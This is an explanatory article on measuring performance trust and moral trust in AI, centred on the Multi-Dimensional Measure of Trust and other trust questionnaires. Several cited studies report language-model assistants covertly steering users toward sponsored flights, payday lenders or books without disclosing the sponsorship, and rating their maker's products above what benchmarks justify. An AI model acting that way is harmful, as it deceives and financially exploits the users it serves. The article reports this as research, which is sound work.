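# Measuring performance trust and moral trust in AI as distinct constructs

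## What it means to trust a machine's performance or its morals

Researchers in psychology and in human factors, the engineering discipline that studies how people work with machines, ask when and why people rely on AI systems and whether they are right to. Much of the older work treats trust as one quantity that runs from low to high. A newer line of work separates performance trust, the belief that a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it is honest, principled and well-meaning.

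Suppose a person asks an AI assistant where to put their savings. The assistant gets every interest rate and fee right, but it steers the person towards an account sold by the company that built it, when a better one exists elsewhere. If asked whether they trust the assistant, the person could reasonably answer yes, because its figures are correct, and also no, because it does not put the customer first. A researcher who asks only that question gets a single number that covers both judgments.

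Real language models can behave much like this. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with background instructions from the company running the chatbot suggesting that they favour airlines that paid it a commission. Eighteen of the 23 recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. In another experiment, the customer asked for a particular airline, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but the models that brought up a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. In a third experiment, with a customer in serious money trouble, all but one of the models recommended a sponsored payday lender in at least 60% of trials.

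The favouritism there came from a soft instruction and benefited sponsors. Models' bias towards their own maker's products looks smaller. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank competing AI products. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results would justify.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review in Nature Reviews Psychology, makes the distinction between performance trust and moral trust one of six principles for the field. It defines moral trust as trusting something to be ethical and sincere, to follow moral norms and to seek to do good. People can place this kind of trust in a machine that has no will, good or otherwise, as long as they judge it as if it could be honest or dishonest.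 Some philosophers hold that a machine can only be relied on, never trusted, but that claim doesn't settle how people actually judge machines. Judgments of performance and morality can also conflict. Autonomous weapons might one day be more efficient than soldiers, but people still strongly disapprove of them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral.

Two more of the principles are that people infer trust from cues, so developers cannot build it into a machine, and that trust differs from both trustworthiness and trusting behaviour. The other three are that trust varies between systems, between people and countries, and with what the person stands to gain. In a preprint that the review cites, which covered 20 systems, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, and morality was the stronger one for killer drones. The last principle is a particular problem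 for measuring moral trust. People are less likely to see an AI as unjust when its unfair decision benefits them, so their ratings of its morals may partly reflect their own interests.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

In everyday speech, people use "trust" for four things that researchers distinguish. Actual trustworthiness is how worthy of trust a system is, whatever people think of it. Perceived trustworthiness is how worthy of trust a person judges it to be. Trust itself is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's advice or handing it a task.

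A gap between actual and perceived trustworthiness is easy to produce. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a language-model assistant. A fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when the assistant promoted it in conversation, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search placement. Most of them didn't notice the steering, so they had no reason to rate the assistant as less honest. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, detection accuracy fell below 10%.

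The usual account of how the four connect comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In this model, a person's level of trust depends on how trustworthy they judge the other party to be and on their general propensity to trust. The person then weighs that trust against the risk they see in the situation and acts only if the trust is greater. The outcome affects their next judgment of the other party's trustworthiness.

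Reliance alone is poor evidence of trust. An employee may cooperate with a distrusted colleague because a manager would punish any betrayal. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to switch it on. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their minds to a similar extent after advice from either.

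Perceived trustworthiness and the attitude of trust are harder to separate in practice. Many questionnaires combine statements such as "I trust the system" with statements such as "the system is reliable", and most trust scores mainly reflect perceived trustworthiness. Everett and colleagues doubt that the two concepts can, or even should, be cleanly separated.

### From ability and benevolence to process and purpose

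The idea that trust involves both competence and character is much older than AI. Mayer and colleagues trace a version of it to Aristotle, who held that listeners judge a speaker's intelligence, character and goodwill. In 1953, psychologists at Yale divided a speaker's credibility into expertise and the motivation to lie. In 1983, the sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished expecting someone to perform a role competently from expecting them to put another's interests above their own. He called the second expectation fiduciary, and it is the one the savings assistant fails to meet. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational AI currently owes its user no fiduciary duty in law.

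Mayer and colleagues settled on three grounds for trusting someone. Ability is the set of skills that gives a person influence in a particular domain, which is why they insist that "Do you trust them?" needs the follow-up "trust them to do what?" Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted person wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, so someone devoted only to profit has integrity only if the person trusting them accepts that principle.

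Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A highly capable manager known for integrity may feel no attachment to the employee, and might use the employee's confession of mistakes for the company's benefit. A kind manager who understands nothing about office politics could wreck the employee's career while trying to help. On this view, the three grounds for trust can be related and still be separable.

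In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* extended the scheme to machines such as autopilots and process controllers. Its three grounds for trust are performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers developed it). Lee and See matched these one to one with ability, integrity and benevolence, but they correspond less closely to performance trust and moral trust than this matching suggests.

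| Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Kind of trust | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Performance trust | Reliability can also count as integrity |
| Integrity | Process | Moral trust, in part | Process includes whether the user understands the algorithm |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Moral trust, in part | Purpose can mean only what the system was designed for |

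Purpose causes the most trouble because Lee and See use the word both for the machine's positive orientation towards the user and for the degree to which people are using the machine as its designers intended. With an autopilot the two usually coincide, since the designer and the pilot both want the aircraft to land safely. They conflict when a company builds the flight-booking assistant to sell sponsored tickets and uses it that way, because the assistant is then being used as intended, but at the customer's expense. Everett and colleagues found this ambiguity in a published questionnaire whose "purpose" items include "The system is programmed specifically to complete this task". A person could agree completely with that statement and still think the task cheats people.

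Process has a similar problem. Someone may understand how a dishonest system works, or not understand how an honest one does, so agreement with "I understand how the system is supposed to work" is not evidence about skill or morals.

Even the word "reliable" can describe either performance, as in an engine that starts every morning, or morals, as in a friend who keeps promises. Mayer and colleagues and Lee and See both sorted the terms of an earlier model by the management scholar Aneil Mishra, but they classified reliability differently. Mayer and colleagues treated a lack of reliability as damage to integrity, while Lee and See put reliability under performance.

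It is also somewhat unclear whose morals a person is rating. Mayer and colleagues describe employees who question a middle manager's integrity after an odd decision, until they learn that the manager's superiors ordered it. Customers who learn that the company told the assistant to push sponsored flights might likewise excuse the assistant and blame the company.

Mayer and colleagues meant their model for parties that people see as acting with a will of their own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather in this sense. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI, holding that AI systems lack agency and that trust in them therefore rests on expectations of consistent performance. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, think this leaves out too much now that people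 converse with these systems and judge them as partners as well as tools. Settling the disagreement requires measuring whether people's judgments of AI have a moral part that varies separately from the rest, not deciding whether AI has agency.

### The vocabulary of measurement

An item is a single word or statement that a respondent rates. A scale is a set of items whose ratings researchers average into one score, though the word can also mean the row of numbers on which people answer. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), the instruction sheet for the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, lists "skilled" among the items for performance trust and "principled" among the items for moral trust. At the time, Ullman and Malle called performance trust "capacity trust".

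Internal consistency is how closely the items of one scale agree. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. The standardised alpha for k items with an average correlation of r is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so four items with an average correlation of .5 have an alpha of .80. Alpha rises with the number of items as well as with their agreement, so a long scale can have a high alpha even if its items measure several different things. For example, one 16-item questionnaire in the review by Everett and colleagues has eight subscales, from technical competence to personal attachment, and an overall alpha of .95.

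Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many things a questionnaire measures. A factor is an unobserved quantity inferred from items whose ratings rise and fall together. The model treats each rating as the factor multiplied by a loading (how strongly the item reflects the factor), plus error. The expected correlation between two items on the same factor is then the product of their loadings. If the items are on different factors, that product is multiplied by the correlation between the factors.

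If four performance items and four moral items all load at .8 on their respective factors, and the two factors correlate at .6, items of the same kind will correlate at .64 and items of different kinds at about .38. This gap shows that there are two factors. Alpha would not reveal it, because alpha for all eight items is about .89, slightly higher than the .88 for either set of four.

In exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the correlations between items to work out how many factors there are and which items belong to each. In confirmatory factor analysis, they fix the grouping beforehand and test how well it reproduces the correlations, ideally in a fresh sample. Sun and colleagues did both with survey data from China and the United States, using 1,546 responses for the exploratory analysis and 1,426 for the confirmatory one. They found four factors for trust in generative AI. Competence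 was separate from benevolence and integrity, which formed a single factor. The other two were affective trust, which is emotional, and perceived risk.

Discriminant validity is evidence that two scales measure different things. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), a study of whether a chatbot's supposed national origin affects its influence, measures of benevolence and integrity clearly lacked it. The researchers used an eleven-item scale that its developers had based on benevolence, integrity and competence, and first modelled these as three factors. Benevolence and integrity correlated at .966. A common check requires each factor to be more closely related to its own items than to any other factor, and this correlation exceeded both of the check's limits (.814 and .899). A two-factor model fitted almost as well, so the researchers merged benevolence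 and integrity and kept competence separate. The relevant correlation for performance trust and moral trust is therefore between competence and the merged factor.

### How the distinction could fail

People may not judge an AI's performance and morals separately. Someone may rate an assistant high or low on everything depending on whether they like it, so that "skilled" and "principled" both reflect one general impression, even though that person could explain the difference between skill and honesty. Malle and Ullman (2023) raise this possibility in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* about the finer subscales of their questionnaire, whose scores often correlate above .50. They suggest that people may distinguish kinds of trust more finely as concepts than when rating a particular robot or human.

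Alternatively, people may hold two judgments that the questionnaire does not detect. A single question about trust cannot distinguish them, and neither can a total score that adds ratings of "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity", as one widely used scale does. The method of analysis can also hide a difference. Malle and Ullman point out that principal components analysis, a close relative of exploratory factor analysis, is designed to group correlated items. But correlated items can measure different things, just as height and weight are distinct even though they are correlated across a population.

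Correlations alone often can't decide between the two explanations, so Malle and Ullman look to experiments that give people new information about one attribute at a time. Suppose researchers tell participants only that an assistant takes secret commissions. If moral ratings fall and performance ratings don't, the participants have two judgments and the questionnaire has measured them separately. If both ratings fall, the result is more ambiguous. The participants may have one overall impression, or they may have two judgments and reasonably infer one from the other, since an assistant that takes commissions on expensive flights probably does give worse advice about flights.

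## How the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust was built and how it is scored

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Daniel Ullman, who wrote his doctoral dissertation there, began work on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) in 2017. They wanted a short questionnaire that could measure trust in people, robots, AI systems and animals. They thought existing questionnaires about trust in robots took too long to fill in, were not based on a theory of trust, or used items taken from research on human relationships or automation.

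Malle and Ullman thought a single question of the form "Do you trust X to do Y?" might be enough when a researcher can name the task. For systems that do many things, some of which nobody can list beforehand, they decided to ask about the attributes that lead people to expect good or bad conduct, such as skill or candour. The MDMT therefore measures perceived trustworthiness, not whether respondents would hand the system a task.

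### From 62 words to five dimensions

Malle and Ullman first collected 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness, including "skilled", "honest" and "responsible", from the research literature and a thesaurus. In a study published in 2018, they asked online participants to place each one on a line between capacity trust, "trusting that an agent is capable of completing a task", and personal trust, "trusting that an agent will not place you at risk".

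The researchers expected two groups of words, but principal components analysis suggested four: Capable ("diligent", "rigorous"), Reliable ("can depend on", "can count on"), Ethical ("principled", "scrupulous") and Sincere ("genuine", "truthful").

Participants disagreed about where the words belonged on the line between the two ends. The analysis used the pattern of their disagreement to find four groups, since a word's average position shows only how close it is to either end. For example, if the participants who moved "genuine" towards the personal end also moved "truthful" that way, wherever they put "principled", then "genuine" and "truthful" would form a group of their own.

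A weakness of this study is that it defines personal trust more in terms of safety than morals. Under this definition, people could have personal trust in a well-made ladder because it doesn't put them at risk, even though they wouldn't call it sincere.

In the next study, Malle and Ullman asked participants to sort 32 trust-related terms and 5 unrelated filler terms into five bins. Four bins were for types of person (reliable, capable, sincere and ethical), and the fifth was for "Other". For the top words in each bin, 51% to 88% of participants agreed on the placement, compared with about 20% expected from random sorting. Most words were placed in the same groups as in the first study. This is good evidence that people understand the words as the researchers do, but weaker evidence for four dimensions, because participants could not merge two bins or create a new one.

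*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Korpan, 2024) describes how Malle and Ullman turned these results into a questionnaire. They kept the top three words for each dimension and added a fourth that seemed, on its face, to belong there. They therefore chose four of the 16 items in version 1 by their own judgment.

A third study did away with the labels. It forms part of Ullman's dissertation, *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2021). Ullman gave 92 people 41 terms and let them make any number of groups from two to six, which they could name afterwards. The literature on trust between people had suggested that benevolence might be missing from the questionnaire, so he made sure to include terms such as "kind", "looks out for others" and "shows goodwill". Although fewer groups would have meant less work, 74%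 of participants made four, five or six. The names they chose most often fell into a pattern, which Malle and Ullman set out by dimension:

| Dimension | Participants' own names for their groups (number of people) |
|---|---|
| Ethical | Moral (30), Loyal (15), Ethical (11) |
| Benevolent | Caring (21), Kind (20), Benevolent (13) |
| Transparent | Honest (28), Authentic (15), Candid (13) |
| Reliable | Dependable (23), Reliable (14), Responsible (14) |
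| Competent | Competent (29), Skilled (17), Capable (14) |

Some of these placements are debatable. "Responsible" counts towards reliability here, though it is also a moral compliment, and "loyal" could fit benevolence as well as ethics. How often each pair of terms shared a group is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the names given to the groups. Four different methods of analysis all produced five clusters from those data. When the researchers mapped the clusters, reliability and competence lay along one axis and the three moral dimensions along another.

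Ullman's participants placed reliability under performance, which agrees with Lee and See but not with Mayer and colleagues.

Benevolence emerged as a dimension only after Ullman put enough words for it on the list. Participants could group only the words they were given, so the study cannot rule out further dimensions. Respect for privacy, for example, might form a group if a researcher supplied several terms for it.

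### The two versions and the answer format

Version 1 of the measure, from 2019, has four dimensions with four items each. In version 2, from 2020, Malle and Ullman increased the number of dimensions to five, kept four items for each, and renamed Capable to Competent and Sincere to Transparent.

| Dimension | Version 1 (16 items) | Version 2 (20 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
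| Capable / Competent | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | four items |
| Sincere / Transparent | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | four items |
| Benevolent | none | four items |

The eight performance words of version 2 appear in *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (2023), an experiment on empathy towards an AI partner. Its researchers used only those eight, as a measure of what they called cognitive trust. The twelve moral words are harder to come by. Malle and Ullman's 2023 paper on the questionnaire does not print them, and the HRI Scale Database's entry on version 2 notes that a blank form is not readily available. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

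The new name "Transparent" could mislead people who work on AI, who usually use "transparency" to mean that someone can see how a system works. Here it means candour, as shown by the participants' own names for the group (honest, authentic, candid). A company could publish its flight-booking assistant's full algorithm, and the assistant could still mislead customers about sponsorship.

Respondents rate how well each word describes the system, from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"). They can also choose "Does Not Fit" if a word cannot sensibly apply. In their instruction sheet for version 1, Ullman and Malle recommend presenting the items in blocks of four, one from each dimension. Otherwise a respondent would see "sincere", "genuine", "candid" and "authentic" in a row and might simply give them all the same number.

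Researchers may also leave out whole dimensions. Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance items may be enough for a self-driving car, while a social robot that can talk may need the moral items too. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), Kohn, de Visser and colleagues describe the MDMT as a questionnaire for robots, but think the option to decline an item makes it easier to adapt to automation.

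Malle and Ullman have a 10-item short form of version 2, with two items per dimension, for studies that measure trust repeatedly. They worry that people who see the same 20 words many times will stop thinking about their answers.

### Scoring one respondent's answers

Suppose a customer has used the flight-booking assistant several times and noticed that it favours sponsored airlines. The customer fills in version 1 as follows.

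| Dimension | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable 6, predictable 5, someone you can count on 4, consistent 6 | 21 ÷ 4 = 5.25 |
| Capable | capable 6, skilled 6, competent 6, meticulous 5 | 23 ÷ 4 = 5.75 |
| Ethical | ethical 2, respectable 3, principled 2, has integrity "Does Not Fit" | 7 ÷ 3 = 2.33 |
| Sincere | sincere 2, genuine "Does Not Fit", candid 1, authentic "Does Not Fit" | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.50 |

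Each dimension's score is the average of the ratings the customer gave. Ullman and Malle treat "Does Not Fit" as a missing value, so the customer's Ethical score is an average of three ratings and the Sincere score an average of two. Entering "Does Not Fit" as a zero would be a mistake, because a zero means the assistant could have the attribute but has none of it.

According to the instruction sheet, each of the two broad scores is the average of its individual item ratings. The performance score is the average of all eight performance ratings, 44 ÷ 8 = 5.50. The moral score is the average of the five moral ratings the customer gave, 10 ÷ 5 = 2.00. Averaging the Ethical and Sincere scores instead would give 1.92, because the two remaining Sincere ratings together would count as much as the three Ethical ones. The two methods give the same result when no answers are missing. In version 2,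 the same rule would average up to eight performance ratings and up to twelve moral ones.

Ullman and Malle give no formula for a total score. Averaging all 13 of this customer's ratings would give 4.15, a little above the middle of the scale. A second customer who found the assistant mediocre in every respect could have the same average.

### How well the items agree

The published figures for internal consistency in version 1 come from a 2019 experiment in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*. Ullman and Malle analysed answers from 759 adults. Each read a short description of a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear reactor facility or an aeroplane, then filled in the MDMT before and after reading that the robot's behaviour had changed. Cronbach's alpha was .92 for both performance dimensions, .81 for Ethical and .79 for Sincere.

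For a four-item scale, a standardised alpha of .92 implies an average correlation of about .74 between items, while alphas of .81 and .79 imply about .52 and .48. People thus treated the performance words as more interchangeable than the moral words.

However, the figures seem to describe changes in ratings, not the ratings themselves, because Ullman and Malle report them immediately after explaining that they calculated the difference between each person's first and second answers. About half the participants read that the robot had improved, and the rest read that it had got worse. Items in the same scale would then tend to rise together in one half and fall together in the other, which raises alpha. The new information also changed the performance ratings more than the moral ones, so part of the gap between the alphas may come from the experiment rather than from the words in the scales.

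Malle and Ullman later reported reliabilities from the .70s to the .90s across both versions, for the separate dimensions and the two broad scores. They write that the short form still has good psychometric properties but give no separate figures for it. It is likely to be less reliable because it has so few items. Two items that correlate at .48 have an alpha of about .65, while four items with the same average correlation have an alpha of about .79.

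A high alpha can also result from items that repeat each other. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst report that two benevolence items on the trust scale they used had more in common than the underlying factor could explain. One was about caring for "our well-being" and the other about being "sincerely concerned" with users' problems. The scale that contained both had an alpha of .94. "Sincere", "genuine" and "authentic" in the MDMT are at least as close in meaning, so English speakers will tend to rate them similarly, whatever the system is like.

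A high alpha also does not show that a set of items measures only one thing, so it cannot by itself justify merging them. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* reports an alpha of .95 for all 16 items together, higher than for any dimension of version 1. The researchers had merged the items because people's performance and moral ratings of the robot in their study were highly correlated.

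Everett and colleagues add that a questionnaire designed for one type of AI may be less consistent when used for another. The MDMT's alphas for imaginary airport robots are therefore only a rough guide to how consistent it would be for language-model assistants. Even perfect agreement between items would not show whether an AI is actually trustworthy.

### Do sorted words describe how people judge a machine?

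Someone who has never used a robot or an AI system could complete all three word studies. The studies show how people organise the vocabulary of trust, which may differ from how they judge a system in front of them. Most diners, for example, could sort "fresh" and "tasty" under food and "polite" and "prompt" under service, but after a lovely evening they might still give the restaurant top marks for all four. Another objection to the second study is that its bins stood for types of person, not types of machine.

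Malle and Ullman acknowledge that people's concepts of trust may be more finely divided than their ratings. The sorting studies cannot establish that people will use the moral and performance words differently when they rate a real system. They are still useful, because a researcher needs to know that respondents understand "principled" as a moral word before interpreting a low score on it.

In *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, Falcon, Hu and Rogers (2026) had 12 people aged 62 to 81 interact with Stretch, an assistive robot, while it did two household tasks. The participants filled in version 2 of the MDMT and two other questionnaires before and after the interaction, then discussed the questionnaires in interviews. Words such as "genuine", "sincere" and "moral" did not match their ideas of what builds trust in a robot, and they preferred words like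 "reliable", "consistent" and "predictable". The researchers concluded that trust questionnaires should name a specific function and setting. Malle and Ullman similarly advise asking "Do you trust X to do Y?" whenever Y is clear.

A study of twelve people and one household robot can't show whether the moral words suit AI in general. Users have more occasions to wonder whether an assistant that recommends flights or loans is sincere than whether a robot doing chores is. What people think builds their trust also differs from what they would object to if they found out about it. The older adults might have cared a good deal about sincerity if they had learned that the robot was secretly reporting on them to an insurance company.

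Korpan's criticism concerns who chose the words. The MDMT's first list came from existing literature and trust scales, which Korpan argues reflect the priorities of an established robotics community that has often excluded Black people, women and queer people. Malle and Ullman asked members of the public to sort the words, while the developers of some other robot questionnaires relied on experts. But they recruited these participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where inattentive answers are a known problem. In the validation sample that Korpan cites, 76.5% of participants described themselves as non-Hispanic white or Euro-American.

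Korpan proposes that researchers design the questionnaire with the people the robot is meant to serve. Participants would first name the attributes that affect their trust, then fill out a draft questionnaire after a physical task with the robot. They would mark each question as essential, useful or unnecessary, and say in interviews whether the questions had let them express the trust they felt. The researchers would revise the draft and repeat the process until the questions stopped changing. In earlier work that used a card game to start conversations with older adults, the topics that came up included privacy and control, neither of which has an item in version 1 of the MDMT.

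Korpan proposes this but does not report trying it. It could well turn up attributes that researchers had missed, but they could not directly compare scores from communities that used different questionnaires. It could also remove the distinction that the MDMT is meant to measure. If the 12 older adults had designed their own questionnaire, they might have left out moral trust. One compromise would be to keep a common set of performance and moral items and let each community add its own.

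### What counts as validation

Two independent assessments of the MDMT appear to disagree about the evidence for its validity, although both cite the same 2021 chapter by Malle and Ullman. One comes from the HRI Scale Database, hosted by George Mason University, whose reviewers check questionnaires on human-robot interaction against 13 guidelines. In the entry for version 1, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*, the reviewers found that the questionnaire meets eight of the guidelines, a rating of 62%, and recorded no test of validity. Everett and colleagues credit the same version with two kinds of validity evidence.

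The difference comes mostly from what each counts as a test of validity. Everett and colleagues count the sorting task as evidence of content validity, meaning that the items represent the concept being measured. They count the experiment with changing robots as evidence of criterion validity, because scores changed in response to information that should affect trust. The database's guideline lists other tests, such as whether scores predict later behaviour, agree with established measures of the same thing, or differ from measures of something else. People understand the words broadly as intended, and their ratings change when a described robot changes, but neither finding shows that someone with a high moral score will rely on the system more, or that the MDMT agrees with other trust questionnaires.

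Version 2's rating of only 23% reflects the paper the reviewers assessed more than the questionnaire itself. The paper is a short summary that leaves much of the detail to Ullman's dissertation. The reviewers marked it as reporting no measure of reliability, although it gives the range of alphas for both versions together. It also doesn't list the items, which is a more practical problem for anyone who wants to check or repeat the work.

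In the dissertation's abstract, Ullman describes the MDMT as validated for both robots and humans, based on experiments in which people received new information about an agent. Two years later, Malle and Ullman wrote more cautiously that future studies still had to show that the dimensions respond differently in particular situations, even if they usually move together. They also suggested testing whether the scores predict anything.

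The questionnaire is also hard to test because there is no well-established standard to compare it with. A new thermometer can be checked in melting ice, but research on human-robot trust has no agreed example of a robot that should score 2 for sincerity. Malle and Ullman's answer is to develop the test cases and the questionnaire together, using each to improve the other. This can become circular. If researchers choose a test case because it moves the Sincere score, they cannot then use it as independent proof that the score measures sincerity.

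## Which other questionnaires separate, merge or omit moral trust

The MDMT is one of many trust questionnaires. A 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues counted 30 scales for trust in technology, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath and colleagues, 2025), and many studies use a single question written for that study. These measures differ in how they handle a respondent's doubts about a system's honesty. Some score these doubts separately, some combine them with other answers in a total score, and some have no item about honesty.

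### Scales with a separate moral score

Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, paired each of Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust with its usual counterpart in research on technology: benevolence with helpfulness, integrity with reliability, and competence with functionality. Based on people's answers, the items fell into two groups instead of three: six about benevolence and integrity, which Choung and colleagues named "human-like trust", and five about competence, which they named "functionality trust". The 2026 study of language models' perceived national origin used this scale.

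The name "human-like trust" could mislead because an AI can seem honest without seeming human, and vice versa. For example, someone can think a bank's chatbot is honest without finding it at all human. Pairing integrity with reliability also means the moral score may partly measure performance.

Sun and colleagues' questionnaire for generative AI divides trust in the same way. Both scales can therefore show whether a user thinks an assistant is skilled but disloyal, but neither can distinguish doubts about its principles from doubts about its goodwill.

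### Moral items inside a single score

The questionnaire that researchers use most for AI dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury published 12 statements about trust in automated systems, drawn from a cluster analysis of words linked to trust in machines. Some papers call it the Trust in Automation Scale and others the Trust between People and Automation scale. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers reverse the ratings for the five negative statements, so that a 6 for "deceptive" becomes a 2, and then average all 12 ratings into a single score.

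The HRI Scale Database lists the statements. The ratings below come from two imaginary customers, one using the flight-booking assistant that gets every fare right but favours sponsors, and the other using an honest one that often gets fares wrong.

| Statement | Type of content | Skilled but disloyal | Honest but inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | Moral | 6 | 1 |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | Moral | 6 | 1 |
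| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | Mixed | 5 | 4 |
| I am wary of the system | General | 5 | 6 |
| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | Mixed | 3 | 4 |
| I am confident in the system | General | 5 | 2 |
| The system provides security | Mixed | 4 | 4 |
| The system has integrity | Moral | 2 | 6 |
| The system is dependable | Performance | 6 | 2 |
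| The system is reliable | Performance | 6 | 2 |
| I can trust the system | General | 3 | 2 |
| I am familiar with the system | Neither | 6 | 5 |
| **Single score** | | **3.92** | **3.92** |

The two customers have opposite complaints but the same score, so a company that saw only the 3.92 wouldn't know whether to fix its fares or its commissions.

Experiments by McGrath and colleagues show the same problem with real respondents. In the first, 270 people read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. In the second, another 270 people read about systems with high or low integrity (operating fairly and in line with the user's goals), with a flight-booking app replacing the medical one. Poor performance lowered the single score by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, depending on the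 system, and low integrity lowered it by 1.5 to 2.5.

McGrath and colleagues consider this a strength, because the scale responds to more than one aspect of trustworthiness. The scale is useful for detecting that something has damaged trust, but the size of a drop in the score shows little about the cause.

### Trust and distrust

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the 12 statements in the Jian scale belong in one score. In the study, 1,485 adults in the United States each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, and filled in the scale after each. For each person, one system worked and the other failed. The working chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the failing one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The working vehicle drove safely through a city, while the failing one seemed not to slow down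 for a pedestrian at a crossing.

A one-factor model fitted their answers badly. Its RMSEA, a common index of misfit, was .157, and the researchers wanted a value below .06. A two-factor model lowered the RMSEA to .103, which was still too high, though two other indices then met their targets. The five negative statements formed a distrust factor and the seven positive ones a trust factor. The two scores correlated at −.70, much less strongly than the correlation of about −.95 that had led Jian and colleagues to treat trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension.

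The statements divide by whether their wording is favourable or unfavourable, not by whether they concern performance or morals, so the distrust score is not a measure of low moral trust. The trust side includes "has integrity" along with "reliable" and "dependable". The distrust side includes "deceptive" and "underhanded", but its other three statements could all describe a system that merely performs badly. People may be wary of a clumsy robot, a car with poor brakes can injure someone, and suspicion of a system's "intent, action, or output" covers both its motives and its mistakes.

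The chatbot videos support the same point. Nothing in them suggested that the failing chatbot had a motive for getting its sums wrong, yet its average distrust score was 4.81, compared with 2.31 for the working one. Its trust score was 2.00, compared with 4.57. Since the systems differed only in performance, the study had little chance of finding a moral factor, even if people do judge an AI's morals separately from its performance.

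The loadings give weak evidence of a separate moral factor. "Has integrity" had a loading of .745 on the trust factor, compared with .960 for "reliable". Squaring these loadings shows that the factor explains about 56% of the variation in the integrity item and 92% in the reliability item. "Deceptive" and "underhanded" had the two lowest loadings on the distrust factor. These three openly moral statements may share something that neither factor captures, but testing this would require more moral statements and an AI that behaves dishonestly.

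The split between trust and distrust might also come from the wording alone. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others overlook negative wording, so favourable and unfavourable statements can form separate factors even when they measure the same thing. Scharowski and colleagues accept this possibility but defend the split on theoretical grounds, arguing that trust and distrust involve different emotions. In their data, positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust.

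They also argue that people can have strong trust and strong distrust at once, for example in a chatbot that writes excellent poems but can't be relied on for scientific references. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have little of either, and on a single scale this newcomer's low score would look the same as a suspicious user's. This is a good reason to report trust and distrust separately. However, the poems and the references are both matters of performance, so someone with no moral concerns could score high on both trust and distrust.

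The researchers advise against ever adding up the scores for all 12 statements. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but still recommend a single average. One of their reasons is its high internal consistency (an alpha of .94), which is weak support for using a single average.

Comparisons of published scores also depend on which statements each study used. In an earlier version of the study, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) recommended dropping "wary" and "familiar", but the 2025 version keeps all 12 statements. By one estimate they cite, more than half of publications that use the scale change its wording.

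### Short scales without moral items

Twelve statements are a lot to answer several times during a task, so McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

They chose the statements that correlated most strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the system. This removed every statement about integrity, which they interpret as a sign that people put performance first when deciding whether to trust AI.

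That conclusion doesn't follow from the method. Only three of the original 12 statements are openly moral, and answers to a statement that measures something different from the majority will correlate less with answers to the rest. If Jian and colleagues had written nine moral statements and three about performance, the same procedure might well have dropped "reliable".

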